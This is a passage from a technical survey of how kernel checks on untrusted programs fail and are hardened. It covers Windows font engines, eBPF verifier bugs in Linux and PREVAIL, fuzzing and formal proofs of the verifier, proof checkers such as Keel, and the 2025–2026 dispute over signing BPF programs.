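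Jurczyk listed eight kinds of flaw across four font engines with common ancestry. They included programs that could run without limit, reads of uninitialised memory and accesses outside bounds, all of which the eBPF verifier is meant to prevent. Adobe Reader and the Windows driver shared the BLEND flaw, so he could build one PDF that used it first to take over Reader and then to escape Reader's sandbox through the 32-bit Windows kernel. Microsoft patched the driver in March and May 2015. In July, CERT/CC's *Windows Adobe Type Manager privilege escalation vulnerability* (2015) warned of another flaw in the driver, for which working attack code had become public in a leak from the surveillance company Hacking Team.

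Jurczyk (2015) recommended taking font processing out of the kernel and every other privileged part of the system, and welcomed Microsoft's plan to run font drivers in user mode, with few rights, in Windows 10. An attacker who exploits a flaw in such a driver controls only a restricted process and needs a second flaw to reach the kernel.

### A second verifier for eBPF

Microsoft released eBPF for Windows as open source in 2021. Its verifier, PREVAIL, came out of academic research published in 2019. *PREVAIL understanding the Windows eBPF verifier* (2023) describes how PREVAIL differs from the Linux verifier.

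The first difference is that PREVAIL records relations between values. Besides limits on single values (x ≤ c), it keeps limits on the difference between two (x − y ≤ c). Suppose p points into a packet that ends at address e, and the program has checked that at least 14 bytes remain. PREVAIL records p − e ≤ −14. If the program then sets q = p + 10, the two facts combine:

q − e = (q − p) + (p − e) ≤ 10 − 14 = −4

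At least four bytes therefore remain at q. The Linux verifier handles packets with a special range field, the one involved in CVE-2026-43030, while PREVAIL treats them like any other pair of related values. The researchers tested several methods on 192 programs from open-source projects. The analysis rejected 64 of them with intervals alone and two with differences. All 192 had already loaded on Linux, so the test gives little evidence about programs that Linux rejects. Differences could not settle the earlier example of two records in an 800-byte buffer, because the safety of that access depends on a sum.

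The second difference is that PREVAIL merges its information about the program's state where two paths meet, instead of following each path separately. If a register is in [0, 13] on one path and [0, 15] on the other, PREVAIL continues once with [0, 15]. It therefore needs no pruning and cannot make the pruning errors behind CVE-2023-2163, though merging can discard details needed to prove that a safe program is safe.

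This analysis needed about five seconds and 1.5 gigabytes of memory for the largest programs, while the Linux verifier needed at most about a second and some megabytes. The researchers therefore proposed running the analysis outside the kernel. Scorpio Software's *Introduction to eBPF for Windows* explains that developers on Windows can also verify a program while compiling it into a driver. They can then have the driver signed.

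In September 2026 PREVAIL turned out to have a kind of soundness bug already seen in Linux. OSV's *CVE-2026-53706* (2026) reports that PREVAIL accepted 32-bit additions and subtractions on pointers. A 32-bit instruction fills the upper half of its result with zeros, so a 64-bit address loses its upper half. The address in the table is invented.

| Step | PREVAIL's record | What the machine does |
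|---|---|---|
| r1 = start of a map value | byte 0 of the value | r1 = 0xffff800012345670 |
| r1 = r1 + 8, in 32 bits | byte 8 of the value | r1 = 0x12345678 |
| Read a byte at r1 | accepted | reads at the wrong address |

Confusion between 32-bit and 64-bit values also caused CVE-2017-16995 and CVE-2020-8835 in the Linux verifier, as well as the LoongArch compiler's error, which truncated 64-bit pointers to 32 bits. PREVAIL has a formal basis that the Linux verifier lacked, but its 2019 implementation did not support 32-bit arithmetic, which developers added in 2022.

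OSV published records of two more PREVAIL soundness bugs the same day. In OSV's *CVE-2026-53670* (2026), PREVAIL did not update the recorded offset when a program added to a register that could hold more than one type of pointer, so later bounds checks used the old offset. Merging paths can create such registers. In OSV's *CVE-2026-53671* (2026), PREVAIL ignored writes to the program's input structure. Version 0.2.4 fixed all three bugs.

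The severity scores, 8.8 for the first bug and 9.3 for the other two, assume an attacker who needs no privileges and can attack over a network. That doesn't fit well with how people use PREVAIL. The Linux kernel has its own verifier, and *eBPF ELFs JMPing Through the Windows* (Johnson, 2022) reports that on Windows only administrators could reach the service that loads programs. The OpenCVE (2026) record for CVE-2026-53706 lists no known exploitation.

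eBPF for Windows also had a weak point outside the verifier. Trellix's *The race to secure eBPF for Windows* describes a buffer overflow in the library that reads program files and passes them to the loading service. An attacker could use the overflow to run code with administrator privileges.

### Better checks, narrower gates and removal

| | Language | Who could supply a program | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
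| nf_tables | Fixed expressions over 16 registers | Any user able to create namespaces | A better check |
| Windows fonts | Full programming languages | Anyone whose document or web page a user opened | Better checks, then removal from the kernel |
| eBPF for Windows | eBPF | Administrators | A better check |

All three had errors, so a small language did not guarantee a correct check, though it did make the check easier to repair. There are few valid register numbers, so Neira Ayuso could list them all in a patch of about 20 lines. Nobody could list every safe charstring, and correcting BLEND did not make the interpreter's other instructions safer.

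Microsoft did restrict how its kernel loaded another kind of file, keyboard layouts. The malware Stuxnet had used a layout flaw to gain privileges. The update that repaired the copied font code also made Windows XP and Server 2003 load layouts only from the system directory, unless a machine already had one registered elsewhere. An attacker then needed write access to the system directory to exploit a layout flaw, and Microsoft considered such flaws harmless from then on. This restriction works because few people install keyboard layouts. A similar one would be harder to apply to fonts, because users open documents with unfamiliar fonts every day, or to nf_tables, because container hosts depend on the namespaces that exposed it.

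Font handling could move out of the kernel because it produces images of letters, which an ordinary process can draw. Packet filters are harder to move because they were put in the kernel to avoid the overhead of sending every packet to user space.

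## Testing the verifier, proving parts of it, and containing its mistakes

Packet filters and most other eBPF programs have to run in the kernel to be fast, so defenders must find the verifier's errors before attackers do, or limit what a wrongly accepted program can reach. Testing takes the least work of the ways to look for errors, but a verifier error usually has no visible effect.

### Why a wrong acceptance goes unnoticed

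Fuzzers such as Syzkaller detect crashes, stalls and kernel warnings, but a wrongly accepted program may cause none of these. The verifier may also record a wrong value for a register that the program never uses in a dangerous way. Testers therefore need an oracle, a method for deciding whether the outcome of a test was right. An oracle that could identify exactly which programs are safe would be as hard to build as a perfect verifier.

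Fuzzers also struggle to generate programs that the verifier accepts. *BRF* (2023) reports that in 48-hour runs, the verifier accepted only 19.5% of the programs that Syzkaller tried to load, and those it accepted were simple. BRF is a fuzzer for the kernel services that programs use once the verifier has accepted them. It writes its test programs as source code and compiles them, so the compiler handles the basic rules.

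Buzzer, the Google fuzzer that found CVE-2023-2163, looks for misbehaviour that is easy to see. According to slides from the 2024 Linux Plumbers Conference, one of its strategies is to attempt writes outside a map, and another is to examine the verifier's log. Buzzer had found two vulnerabilities by then.

*Finding Correctness Bugs in eBPF Verifier* (EuroSys 2024) describes BVF, a fuzzer that generates structured programs likely to pass the verifier and adds checks to catch run-time errors in the accepted ones. An accepted program should never make such an error, so each one is evidence of a verifier bug. BVF found 11 unknown vulnerabilities in eBPF, six of them in the verifier's logic, although Syzkaller and Buzzer had already tested the same code. But BVF can't detect an error in the verifier's record of a program's registers if the program does nothing illegal when it runs.

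### Using the verifier to test itself

Sun and Su (2024), in *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding*, found a test oracle that works on harmless programs. The verifier's estimate for a register must include every value the register holds when the program runs. So they run an accepted program, record the values, and build a second program that does something forbidden if those values occur. A correct verifier must reject the second program.

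In their example, lines 2 to 6 and the exit are the original program, and the other lines are the test:

```
 1   r9 = 0
 2   stack[-40] = -1           (eight bytes)
 3   r1 = stack[-40]
 4   r2 = 1
 5   if r1 < 0, go to 7
 6   r2 = 0
 7   r9 = r9 + r1
 8   r9 = r9 * r2
 9   if r9 is not -1, go to 11
10   forbidden operation
11   exit
```

When the original program runs, r1 ends up as −1 and r2 as 1. Lines 7 and 8 combine them into r9, which must then be −1, so the second program reaches line 10. The verifier accepted it anyway.

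| Line | Verifier's record | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | r1 = 4,294,967,295 | r1 = −1 |
| 5 | r1 is not negative, so no jump | jumps to line 7 |
| 8 | r9 = 0 | r9 = −1 |
| 9 | skips line 10 | reaches line 10 |

The cause was a type conversion in the verifier. When a program stored a constant on the stack, the verifier converted it to an unsigned 32-bit number and lost the sign. The original program was safe, so a fuzzer that checked only its behaviour would have missed the bug. Sun and Su showed that an attacker could use the bug to become root, and their fix, which deletes the conversion, went into the mainline and stable kernels. CVE-2017-16995 was the reverse error, in which the verifier recorded −1 while the register held 4,294,967,295.

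In one month the method found 15 previously unknown bugs in the verifier, and developers had fixed ten of them by the time the paper appeared. Two of the 15 were exploitable. One let a user with only CAP_BPF become root and had been in the kernel for four years. Exploiting the other required CAP_PERFMON.

Paul Chaignon of the networking company Isovalent objects in his Linux Plumbers Conference slides, *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle* (2025), that the tool is not open source, that it doesn't point to the faulty value, and that combining registers loses precision. If r2 in the example had been an unknown number, the verifier would have recorded r9 as unknown too, whatever it had recorded for r1. Since an unknown number might be −1, it would have rejected the second program, and the error in r1 would have gone undetected.

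Chaignon's alternative, based on an idea from Dmitry Vyukov, puts the oracle in the kernel. He says the kernel saves the verifier's estimates at the points where the verifier prunes, compares them with the real values when the program runs, and prints a warning if a value doesn't fit its estimate. In his demonstration, the warning was for register r6, where the verifier had again lost the sign of a constant. The December 2025 draft covered only numbers in registers, and only programs that the interpreter runs. It did not yet support programs with subprograms, and he left open whether it could check pointers, which cause about as many verifier bugs as number ranges do.

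### A code audit

The eBPF Foundation hired the security firm NCC Group to review the verifier's source code. No complete specification exists, so the reviewers first had to identify the properties that the verifier tries to prove. *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra et al., 2026) cites research which found that kernel developers often describe these properties only informally, on mailing lists and in code comments. The reviewers then read the verifier's main logic, which simulates a program's instructions, and looked for ways to get around its rules.

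The Linux Foundation's *Threat Model and Independent Verifier Audit Examine the Security of eBPF* concludes that the eBPF community had been highly effective at identifying bugs and efficient at fixing them. That judgement is about how developers respond to errors, so it doesn't imply that few remain. Sun and Su found 15 errors in a month, which suggests that more than a few do.

Alpha-Omega, a project that funds security work on open-source software, reports validated findings from further auditing of eBPF. It also supports an extension of KASAN, the kernel's detector for memory errors, to JIT-compiled BPF programs. With KASAN, an illegal memory access by a program the verifier accepted can produce a report that a fuzzer will detect.

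### What the proofs cover

Tests find errors only for the programs and values tried, but a proof can cover every value. For instance, the 2021 paper on tristate numbers proved that the kernel's rule for adding them is sound for all inputs.

Agni, a tool from the same research group, extends this to the intervals. It translates the kernel's C code for the range analysis into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a formula. The solver looks for a case that would break the rule. For a comparison, this is a pair of numbers that fit the verifier's estimates before the test and pass the test, but fall outside its estimates for the path where the test succeeds. If the solver shows that no such pair exists, the rule is sound. In 2022, Sanjit Bhat and Hovav Shacham also formally verified the range analysis.

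Because Agni starts from the C code, developers can repeat the proof when the code changes. Cai and colleagues report that Agni now runs as part of the verifier's continuous integration, the automatic tests for proposed changes. Vishwanathan and colleagues say Agni has proved the arithmetic and jump rules sound in Linux versions up to 7.1-rc1.

Agni's proof covers the rules for numbers but not the rest of the verifier, including pointer types, pruning, helper declarations and whether the verifier applies each rule at the right moment. Even a sound rule for OR would not have prevented CVE-2026-31413, because the verifier skipped the instruction on one of the two copies of its state. Sun and Su also found errors in the range analysis after others had verified it. They note that a specification can be incomplete or differ from the code the kernel runs.

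The JIT compilers need their own proofs. Jitterbug, a framework that Nelson and colleagues published in 2020, defines correct translation and checks compilers against that definition largely automatically, one BPF instruction at a time. They used it to build a verified compiler for 32-bit RISC-V processors and found 16 previously unknown bugs in five existing Linux JIT compilers. The x86 jump-distance error that Krysiuk reported the following year was a different kind of bug because it arose from how the compiler combined several passes over the whole program.

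### Branches that can never run

The work on empty abstractions, published in November 2026, addresses a gap in the proofs of the range analysis. Those proofs assume that at least one number fits all five of the verifier's descriptions of a register. This is true on every path the program can take, but on other paths the descriptions may contradict each other, and the proofs don't cover what the verifier does next. As described earlier, it discarded the register's bounds and continued, which sometimes led it to reject a safe program.

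To recognise these paths, the verifier must detect when two descriptions have no number in common. Comparing only their smallest and largest members can miss this. For example, the tnum x100 stands for 4 and 12, so its range overlaps the interval [5, 11], but the interval contains neither number.

Vishwanathan and colleagues solve this with an operation called step. For an abstract value a and a number z, step(a, z) is the smallest member of a that is greater than z. An interval [L, U] then shares a number with a exactly when

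L is in γ(a), or step(a, L) ≤ U

The interval [5, 11] and x100 have no values in common, because 5 is not a member of x100 and the next member is 12, which is greater than 11. The verifier can therefore drop the path. For the earlier pair, [10, 14] and 1x0x, the next member after 10 is 12, which is within the interval, so the path stays. The calculation takes a fixed number of machine operations regardless of the interval's size, and a full version covers all five descriptions at once.

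The contradictions had led the verifier to reject some programs, but had not made it accept unsafe ones. A mistake in the new check could do that, because the verifier would not examine a path that the check wrongly dropped. The researchers therefore used the proof assistant Lean and the solver Z3 to prove that the step operation for tnums is correct. The full check removed the contradictions on impossible branches, with an average overhead of 1.48% on the kernel's own tests and on production programs such as Cilium's. The mainline kernel has adopted the step operation.

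### Programs that bring their own proof

Even a sound verifier with the new check rejects the program with two stack traces (lists of the functions running at a given moment) in one 800-byte buffer. The first trace takes s bytes and the second may use the remaining 800 − s, but the verifier doesn't track how the two lengths are related.

Keeping track of such relations in the kernel would take more time and more code. Proof-carrying BPF leaves the hard work to user space instead. When the verifier can't establish that an access is safe, it writes down what it would need to know:

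```
P             0 <= s <= 800             what the path guarantees
C             s + (800 - s) <= 800      what safety requires
P and not C                             what the proof has to refute
```

If no value of s satisfies the last line, the access is always safe. The user-space solver cvc5 searches for a proof that no such value exists, and a small checker in the kernel examines each step, which is much easier than finding the proof. The kernel does not have to trust the user or the solver, because a proof with a wrong step should fail the check.

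The proof for the stack traces has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. In outline it runs as follows.

| Steps | Result |
|---|---|
| 3 to 22 | The second trace starts at byte s |
| 1, 2, 23 and 24 | It may extend to s + (800 − s), which is 800 |
| 25 to 29 | "The end is greater than 800" is false |
| 30 to 32 | Assuming that the access is unsafe leads to a contradiction |

Most of the steps, 3 to 22, only show that conversions between 32 and 64 bits leave s unchanged.

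Cai and colleagues describe two versions of the idea. In the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), the kernel pauses verification and requests a proof from user space. In Proof-Carrying BPF, the compiler runs a copy of the verifier in advance and stores the proofs in the program file. An earlier project, ExoBPF, tried to attach proofs to eBPF programs, but the proofs were very large and its developers gave up. The newer systems require a proof only where the verifier's ordinary analysis fails, and they have enabled the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs it used to reject.

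### Thirteen bugs in the proof checker

With this design, the kernel depends on the proof checker as well as the verifier. BCF's checker has about 5,000 lines of C, and when Cai and colleagues tried to formalise it, they found 13 bugs.

| Kind of error | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked steps | 1 | Accepts any equation the user supplies |
| Unsound rules | 6 | Ignores that a product can overflow |
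| Missing checks | 4 | Accepts a number where a rule needs a true-or-false value |
| Memory errors | 2 | Writes past the end of an array |

In the 361 program files used to evaluate BCF, 7.2% of all proof steps were accepted without a check, including one in the proof for the stack traces. Those proofs were valid, so nobody had noticed the missing check.

One of the unsound rules replaces the comparison "y × a is less than x × a" with three conditions: y and x differ, a is not 0, and y is less than x exactly when a is positive. This is correct for ordinary integers but not for fixed-width registers, where products can overflow. In 8 bits, signed numbers run from −128 to 127, so if y = 64, x = 0 and a = 2, the product y × a wraps around from 128 to −128. That is less than x × a, which is 0, so the comparison is true. But y is not less than x although a is positive, so the replacement is false.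 Because the rule equates a true statement with a false one, it can be used to prove any formula. The researchers used it to build a forged proof that worked for every formula, and a kernel with BCF's checker accepted their forgeries. An attacker could therefore have made the kernel waive any failed safety check.

The researchers had to apply BCF's patches to Linux 6.19-rc1 for their tests, so the faulty checker was not in the standard kernel, and these bugs did not affect that kernel's users.

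Their replacement, Keel, accepts the same proofs. They first wrote the checker as a mathematical function in Lean and proved that it accepts a proof only if the formula has no solution. Then they rewrote it in a small subset of C and proved that this version accepts nothing the function would reject. They also proved that the C version never makes an illegal memory access, frees all the memory it allocates, and uses time and memory at most proportional to the size of its input. Without the time limit, an attacker could stall the kernel with a small proof that takes a very long time to check.

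In Keel, the rule about products also requires the result to be wide enough to hold the whole product. Keel keeps 164 rules of this kind in a table, so developers can add one by proving that rule alone. The researchers added 13 without changing the C functions, writing a median of 35 lines of Lean for each.

Inside the kernel, Keel checks proofs 1.3 times as fast as BCF's checker overall. Both take about 12 to 13 microseconds on 98.6% of the proofs. On the larger ones, Keel's median time is 55 microseconds and BCF's is 110, mainly because Keel never stores the same expression twice and can compare expressions by position. Keel uses a median of 13 kilobytes of memory, compared with 10 for BCF's checker. Kernels with either checker accepted the same 1,226 of 1,588 real program files. Keel also processed 64 million altered proofs without crashing, hanging or leaking memory.

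Keel has about 6,600 lines of C, and more than 65,000 lines of proof connect this code to the Lean function and bound how much computation it uses. The researchers used two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, to help write the proofs. Lean checks every proof, so an error by the AI can't make a false theorem pass. People still have to check that the theorems state the right thing, and the researchers say they set the goals and the design themselves.

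Keel's guarantee assumes that several other parts are correct, including the C compiler, a 268-line program that prints the verified code as C, and the researchers' descriptions of C, machine arithmetic and the kernel functions that Keel calls. It also assumes that the verifier writes the right formula. If an unsound rule has already led the verifier to record s as at most 800 when s can be larger, the formula will be wrong, and Keel will correctly accept a proof that does not show the access is safe. Keel does not check accesses that the verifier approves without a proof.

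### Limiting what an accepted program can do

Run-time protection assumes that the verifier will accept some unsafe programs. The masks described earlier, which the kernel inserts before pointer arithmetic, protect only that operation. Checking every memory access would cover more, but Huang and colleagues consider this too slow for high-performance programs. They found, however, that static analysis of public eBPF programs left only 37 to 85 memory operations, or 1.62% to 3.74%, not fully proven safe. Checking only those would presumably add much less overhead.

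Some rules are hard to enforce with static analysis. Huang (2026), in *Research Update*, gives execution limits and the validity of helper arguments as examples, and introduces ePass, which combines the verifier with run-time enforcement. Jia's team exploited weaknesses in both areas in 2023, with the nested loops that could have run for millions of years and the null pointer that crashed bpf_sys_bpf.

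Isolation restricts the memory a program can reach, even if the verifier wrongly accepted the program. *Improving eBPF Complexity with a Hardware-backed Isolation Environment*, a 2024 proposal for a Linux Plumbers Conference talk, attributes 36 of eBPF's 60 CVEs to the verifier, so isolation could at best contain most of them. Another motive for the proposal was that the verifier rejects many legal programs.

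Isolation designs differ in how they confine a program and how much overhead they add. MOAT, published by Lu and colleagues in 2024, uses Intel's memory protection keys, which let the processor block access to whole groups of memory pages. SafeBPF has two versions. One is software-based and adds instructions to keep each access inside the program's own region. The other uses the memory tagging of Arm processors, which requires the tag in a pointer to match the tag on the memory. Application benchmarks ran up to 4% slower with SafeBPF and up to 10% slower with the SandBPF prototype, but each team chose its own benchmarks, so these figures can't be used to rank the designs.

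In KFlex (Dwivedi, Iyer and Kashyap, 2024), the verifier still protects the kernel's memory, while run-time checks protect the program's own memory. This lets programs use data structures that the verifier can't analyze. The checks add little overhead, but a verifier error about kernel memory is as dangerous under KFlex as without it.

Isolation also leaves a gap, because a confined program can still call helpers, which run with full access to the kernel. This can cause a leak even without a verifier bug or an attacker, as happened with the tracing program filetop. It reports the names of files in use, and it copies each name by calling a helper that reads kernel memory. Its developers passed the size of the destination, 4,096 bytes, instead of the length of the name, so the program copied up to about 4 kilobytes of neighbouring kernel memory into a map that user space can read.

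Dasu and colleagues found kernel addresses in this data, enough to work out where the kernel sits in memory. Linux randomises that location at start-up to hinder attacks. The verifier correctly accepted filetop under its own rules, because the destination had room for 4,096 bytes and the length of a file name cannot be determined from the bytecode.

HEIMDALL adds a check on the source code for such cases. A language model translates a C program into Rust, using a library whose version of the helper stops at the end of the name. A solver then looks for any input on which the old and new bytecode behave differently, so nobody has to trust the language model. A difference means that either the translation is wrong or the original had a bug. Of 115 programs, HEIMDALL translated 109 and proved that the translations behave like the originals, apart from the safety errors it is meant to remove.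 It also found nine bugs in real programs. Two of the bugs leaked kernel addresses, and developers have fixed eight of the nine. The translated program still has to pass the verifier, so a memory error has to get past two separate checks. This helps developers who want their programs to be safe, but an attacker can skip the translation and load bytecode directly.

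## Signing BPF programs

A digital signature on a program is evidence that a particular signer approved it and that nobody has changed it since. The signer computes the signature from the program's bytes with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The verifier examines what a program can do, regardless of who wrote it. The table shows which of the two checks can stop a harmful program.

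| | The program breaks the verifier's rules | The program obeys the rules but does harm |
|---|---|---|
| An approved signer signed it | Verifier | Neither |
| A stranger wrote it, or someone altered it after signing | Signature check and verifier | Signature check |

If an approved signer forgets a bounds check, only the verifier can stop the program. Neither the verifier nor the signature check stops an approved signer's mistake if it breaks no verifier rule. For example, filetop, a tracing program that accidentally leaked kernel memory, would have passed both checks. A malicious signer can deliberately write a harmful program that follows the rules, such as a firewall that lets one particular address through. A malicious signer who knows of a soundness bug can also get past the verifier. The signature check protects against strangers better than the verifier does, since the verifier would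 accept a stranger's program that drops every packet.

According to *BPF signing* in the Linux kernel documentation, a valid signature "establishes origin and integrity, not safety". A signed program therefore needs the same capabilities as an unsigned one, and the verifier still checks it.

### Why the signed bytes are not the loaded bytes

Signing a kernel module is fairly simple, because the developer signs a file and the kernel checks the same file. With BPF, both the kernel and the usual loading library, libbpf, rewrite the program after the developer has built it.

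| What they rewrite | Why it differs |
|---|---|
| References to maps | The kernel assigns a map's file descriptor when the application creates the map |
| Positions of fields in kernel records | They change from one kernel version to the next |
| References to kernel functions and variables | Their numbers and addresses depend on the running kernel |
| Global variables | The loading process turns them into maps |

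In the packet-counting program, the application put the map's file descriptor into instruction 6. If the descriptor is 3 on the developer's machine and 7 on the target machine, the bytes differ and a signature made on the first fails on the second. The developer can't sign the final bytes in advance, because those bytes depend on a kernel the developer may never have seen.

A signature on the instructions alone would also leave out the program's maps, whose contents affect its behaviour. If a program blocks only the operations listed in a map, emptying the map makes it allow everything without changing its instructions.

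### A signed program that loads the others

In October 2025 LWN reported that signing patches by the BPF developer KP Singh had been merged for Linux 6.18. Under his scheme the developer signs a small BPF program called the loader, which installs the real programs. The loader reads them from an array map called the metadata map, which also holds descriptions of the maps they need, the initial values of those maps and a list of the adjustments the loader must make.

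The developer's tool, bpftool, computes a hash of the metadata, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. Singh (2025), in *libbpf*, builds this expected hash into the loader's own instructions. The steps are:

```
On the developer's machine
  M = the metadata
  H = hash of M
  L = the loader's instructions, with H among them as a constant
  S = signature over L

On the target machine
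  1  the application creates a map that only L may use, and copies M into it
  2  it freezes the map, so user space can no longer write to it
  3  the kernel computes the map's hash and stores it with the map
  4  the kernel checks S against L, and the verifier checks L
  5  L runs, compares the stored hash with H, and stops if they differ
  6  L creates the maps, adjusts the real programs and loads them
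```

If someone alters the metadata, its hash no longer matches H. If they also replace H, the loader's signature check fails. One signature therefore covers the whole chain, as long as the loader makes the comparison in step 5.

The loader can be signed because it needs no modification. It performs a fixed series of bpf() operations and refers to its map by position in a list, not by file descriptor. The programs it installs differ from machine to machine, and their final bytes are unsigned. The kernel trusts their origin because a signed program produced them from approved data.

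### Hornet's objections

The first version of Hornet, a Linux security module from Microsoft, predates Singh's scheme. Boscaccy (2025), in *security*, proposed in April 2025 to append the contents of a program's maps to its instructions and check one signature over both. Starovoitov (2025), in *security*, replied that this served only Microsoft's own use and that nobody had thought through how it would work for others. After Linux accepted Singh's scheme, Boscaccy rebuilt Hornet as an addition to that scheme.

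One objection to step 5 was that the kernel checked the loader's signature but left the loader to check the metadata. Bottomley (2026), in *-next status as at v7.1-rc6*, asked how a signer who is given a loader and a map could know, without disassembling the loader, that it compares the hashes. Moore (2026), who maintains the framework for security modules, made the same point in that thread on behalf of administrators, who would have to examine every loader on their systems, including those that vendors supply only in binary form.

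Audit logs were another concern. A security module decides whether to admit the loader before the loader runs, so a log could record a verified signature before anything had checked the programs inside the metadata, according to *Reintroduce Hornet LSM* (Boscaccy, 2026).

He also warned of a gap between check and use, because the loader compared a stored hash and not the map's current contents. Singh (2026), in *bpf, libbpf*, fixed one case of this in May. Freezing a map blocks writes from user space but not from BPF programs, so everything depends on the restriction in step 1 that reserves the map for the loader. If the application left that restriction out, the following could happen:

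| Step | Contents of the map | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| The application fills and freezes the map | approved programs | none yet |
| The kernel computes the hash | approved programs | matches H |
| Another BPF program writes to the map | altered programs | still matches H |
| The loader compares the hashes | altered programs | accepted |

Starovoitov questioned whether this was a problem, since only the loader can use a reserved map (quoted in Borkmann 2026, *bpf, libbpf*). But the application creates the map and could have left it unreserved. Singh's fix makes the loader stop if the map is unreserved.

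A Hornet signature also contains a list of map hashes. According to *Hornet* in the Linux kernel documentation, after the verifier finishes, the module looks for each listed hash among the maps the program uses, and the load fails if one is missing. The maps must be frozen, and Hornet does not check which position each map occupies.

The 2025 version of Hornet rejected badly signed programs itself. The 2026 version leaves that to other security modules and passes them one of seven results. One result means that the program is unsigned. Another means that its signature is valid but lists no map hashes, which is what Hornet reports for loaders signed under Singh's scheme. Administrators may differ on whether to admit those loaders. Boscaccy's patches also let IPE (Integrity Policy Enforcement), an existing module that restricts which code may run, use these results.

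### Refusal and redesign

Moore (2026), in *security*, merged Hornet into his development branch on 13 May 2026, with Starovoitov's formal objection on record. On 2 June a change in the BPF code broke the build of linux-next, the tree where developers combine upcoming changes for testing. In response, Borkmann objected that Hornet interfered with BPF's internals and that several competing ways to sign programs would confuse users. Moore (2026), in *linux-next*, answered that Hornet would not exist if the BPF developers had worked with Boscaccy on the goals he had described.

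That day Linus Torvalds, who decides what enters the standard kernel, wrote that he would never merge it (Torvalds (2026), in *-next status as at v7.1-rc6*). Brown then marked Hornet as broken in the test tree (Brown (2026), in *linux-next*). Two days after his refusal, Torvalds said that he was not competent to choose between two models of verification and had to rely on the maintainers of the code concerned. He also saw no point in a security module checking whether a signature had passed, because a program with a bad signature doesn't load anyway.

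That is true of the loader's own signature. But at the time, the kernel had not yet checked the metadata when a security module made its decision, and an administrator had to trust the loader to do the comparison later.

Borkmann posted a redesign on 10 June that accepted much of this criticism. The signature now covers the loader's instructions followed by the metadata itself, and the kernel checks both before it calls the security modules. *Verify BPF signed loader at load time* (Borkmann, 2026) removed the comparison from the loader. According to the description of the patch's fourth version, Boscaccy had proposed "in several forms" that one signature cover the loader and its maps.

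An early draft of the redesign also had a check-to-use gap. An application gives the kernel a list of file descriptors for the maps. If the kernel reads that list once to check the signature and again to run the program, the application can swap a map between the two reads. The review tool sashiko flagged this, and Borkmann moved the signature check into the verifier, which now reads the list once and uses the same maps for both steps. After the signature check, the verifier refuses any further map the program tries to use.

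Moore objected to the new order of the checks because Borkmann had moved an existing security hook. Borkmann argued that a module that allows only signed programs has to accept or reject a program after the signature check but before the verifier's compute-intensive analysis. Moore offered to withdraw his objection if Borkmann combined two of the patches. The BPF developers applied the sixth version of the series to their tree on 8 July (patchwork-bot+netdevbpf, 2026, *Verify BPF signed loader at load time*).

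| | Singh's scheme | Hornet | July 2026 redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signature covers | the loader, with the metadata's hash inside it | the loader and a list of map hashes | the loader and the metadata |
| What checks the metadata | the loader, when it runs | Hornet, after the verifier | the kernel, before the verifier's main analysis |
| Status | in Linux since 6.18 | refused in June 2026 | in the BPF developers' tree since July 2026 |

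Hornet lost, but the kernel now does most of what its supporters wanted. Loaders that developers generated with older tools have to be regenerated.

### A signature has no effect without a policy

Linux still loads unsigned BPF programs. The kernel records whether each program is unsigned or has a verified signature, but an administrator who wants to admit only signed programs needs a security module that acts on this record. According to the Linux kernel documentation, none of the modules that come with the kernel does so yet. An administrator can write one in BPF.

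Such a policy must specify which keys it accepts. The process that loads a program also chooses the keyring, the collection of public keys against which the kernel checks the signature, and it may choose a system keyring or one of its own. An attacker with the right to load BPF could therefore create a key, put it in a personal keyring, sign a program with it and get the verdict "verified". The documentation's example policy prevents this by accepting only system keyrings and keyrings on a list. In late August 2026, developers proposed a keyring reserved for BPF, with a boot parameter that controls whether it is sealed, according to syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026).

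### Protecting a policy after it has loaded

The kernel checks a signature once, when the program loads. An attacker who can later detach a security policy, or edit the map that holds its rules, doesn't need to forge a signature. Hornet's documentation lists attacks after loading among the threats Hornet does not prevent.

This matters more as BPF programs take on security work. Since 2020 they have been able to act as security modules, and systemd is one project that uses them this way. In a talk at a 2026 summit of kernel developers, summarised in LinuxBot's *Securing BPF LSMs against tampering*, Christian Brauner said he wanted a way to guarantee that nobody can remove such programs or tamper with their private data.

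The example policy for signatures has this weakness. It keeps its list of accepted keyrings in an ordinary map, so a process that can write to the map can add its own keyring. An administrator could freeze the map, but then nobody could remove a compromised keyring without replacing the policy. Replacing it requires the power to remove the old policy, which Brauner wanted to restrict, so the designer of such a system has to decide who keeps that power.

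### Checking programs before they reach the machine

Linux runs the verifier on the machine where the program will run. When a Windows developer verifies a program in advance and ships it as a signed driver, the user's machine relies on the signer having run the verifier and on the verifier having been correct at the time. A driver verified before PREVAIL's fixes of September 2026 still has a valid signature, so its developer has to verify it again.

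Linux avoids this problem by verifying programs again at every load, so a fixed verifier also checks programs signed before the fix. However, a new kernel may reject a program that an earlier one accepted.

On Android, eBPF programs have to come from the signed system, as Żenczykowski noted when he proposed to block later loads. Verified boot covers the whole system, including these programs, so they don't need their own signatures. Google or a phone maker can replace a faulty program by updating the system. The weak point is a privileged process that an attacker takes over while the phone is running.

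### Stolen keys and old versions

A thief with a signing key can sign any program, and then only the verifier protects the kernel. The owner can remove the public key from the keyring, but this also blocks every legitimate program signed with the stolen key until somebody signs it with a different key. Programs that the thief has already loaded keep running, because the kernel doesn't repeat the signature check.

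Old versions are a more ordinary danger, because an attacker can exploit them without stealing anything. Suppose a company signed filetop before filetop's developers fixed its leak of kernel addresses. The old version's signature is still valid, so an attacker who may load only signed programs can load that version and read the addresses. This is a rollback attack.

To stop it, a policy has to tell the versions apart, which is difficult because the kernel records the keyring that matched the signature but not the individual key or a version number. A policy could keep a list of hashes of withdrawn loaders. This would have worked in Singh's original scheme, because each loader contained the hash of its own metadata. Since the redesign, two versions that differ only in a constant inside the real program can have identical loaders, so the policy would also have to examine the metadata.

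Another remedy is to include a version number in the signed data and have the machine refuse anything older than the newest version it has accepted. The machine then has to store that number where an attacker can't reset it, and an administrator can no longer return to an old version if a new one is broken. The Linux scheme has no such number. A signer can get a similar effect by using a new key for each release and removing the old key from every machine, but then has to re-sign every program that is still good.

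## What the record implies for signed policy programs on AI chips

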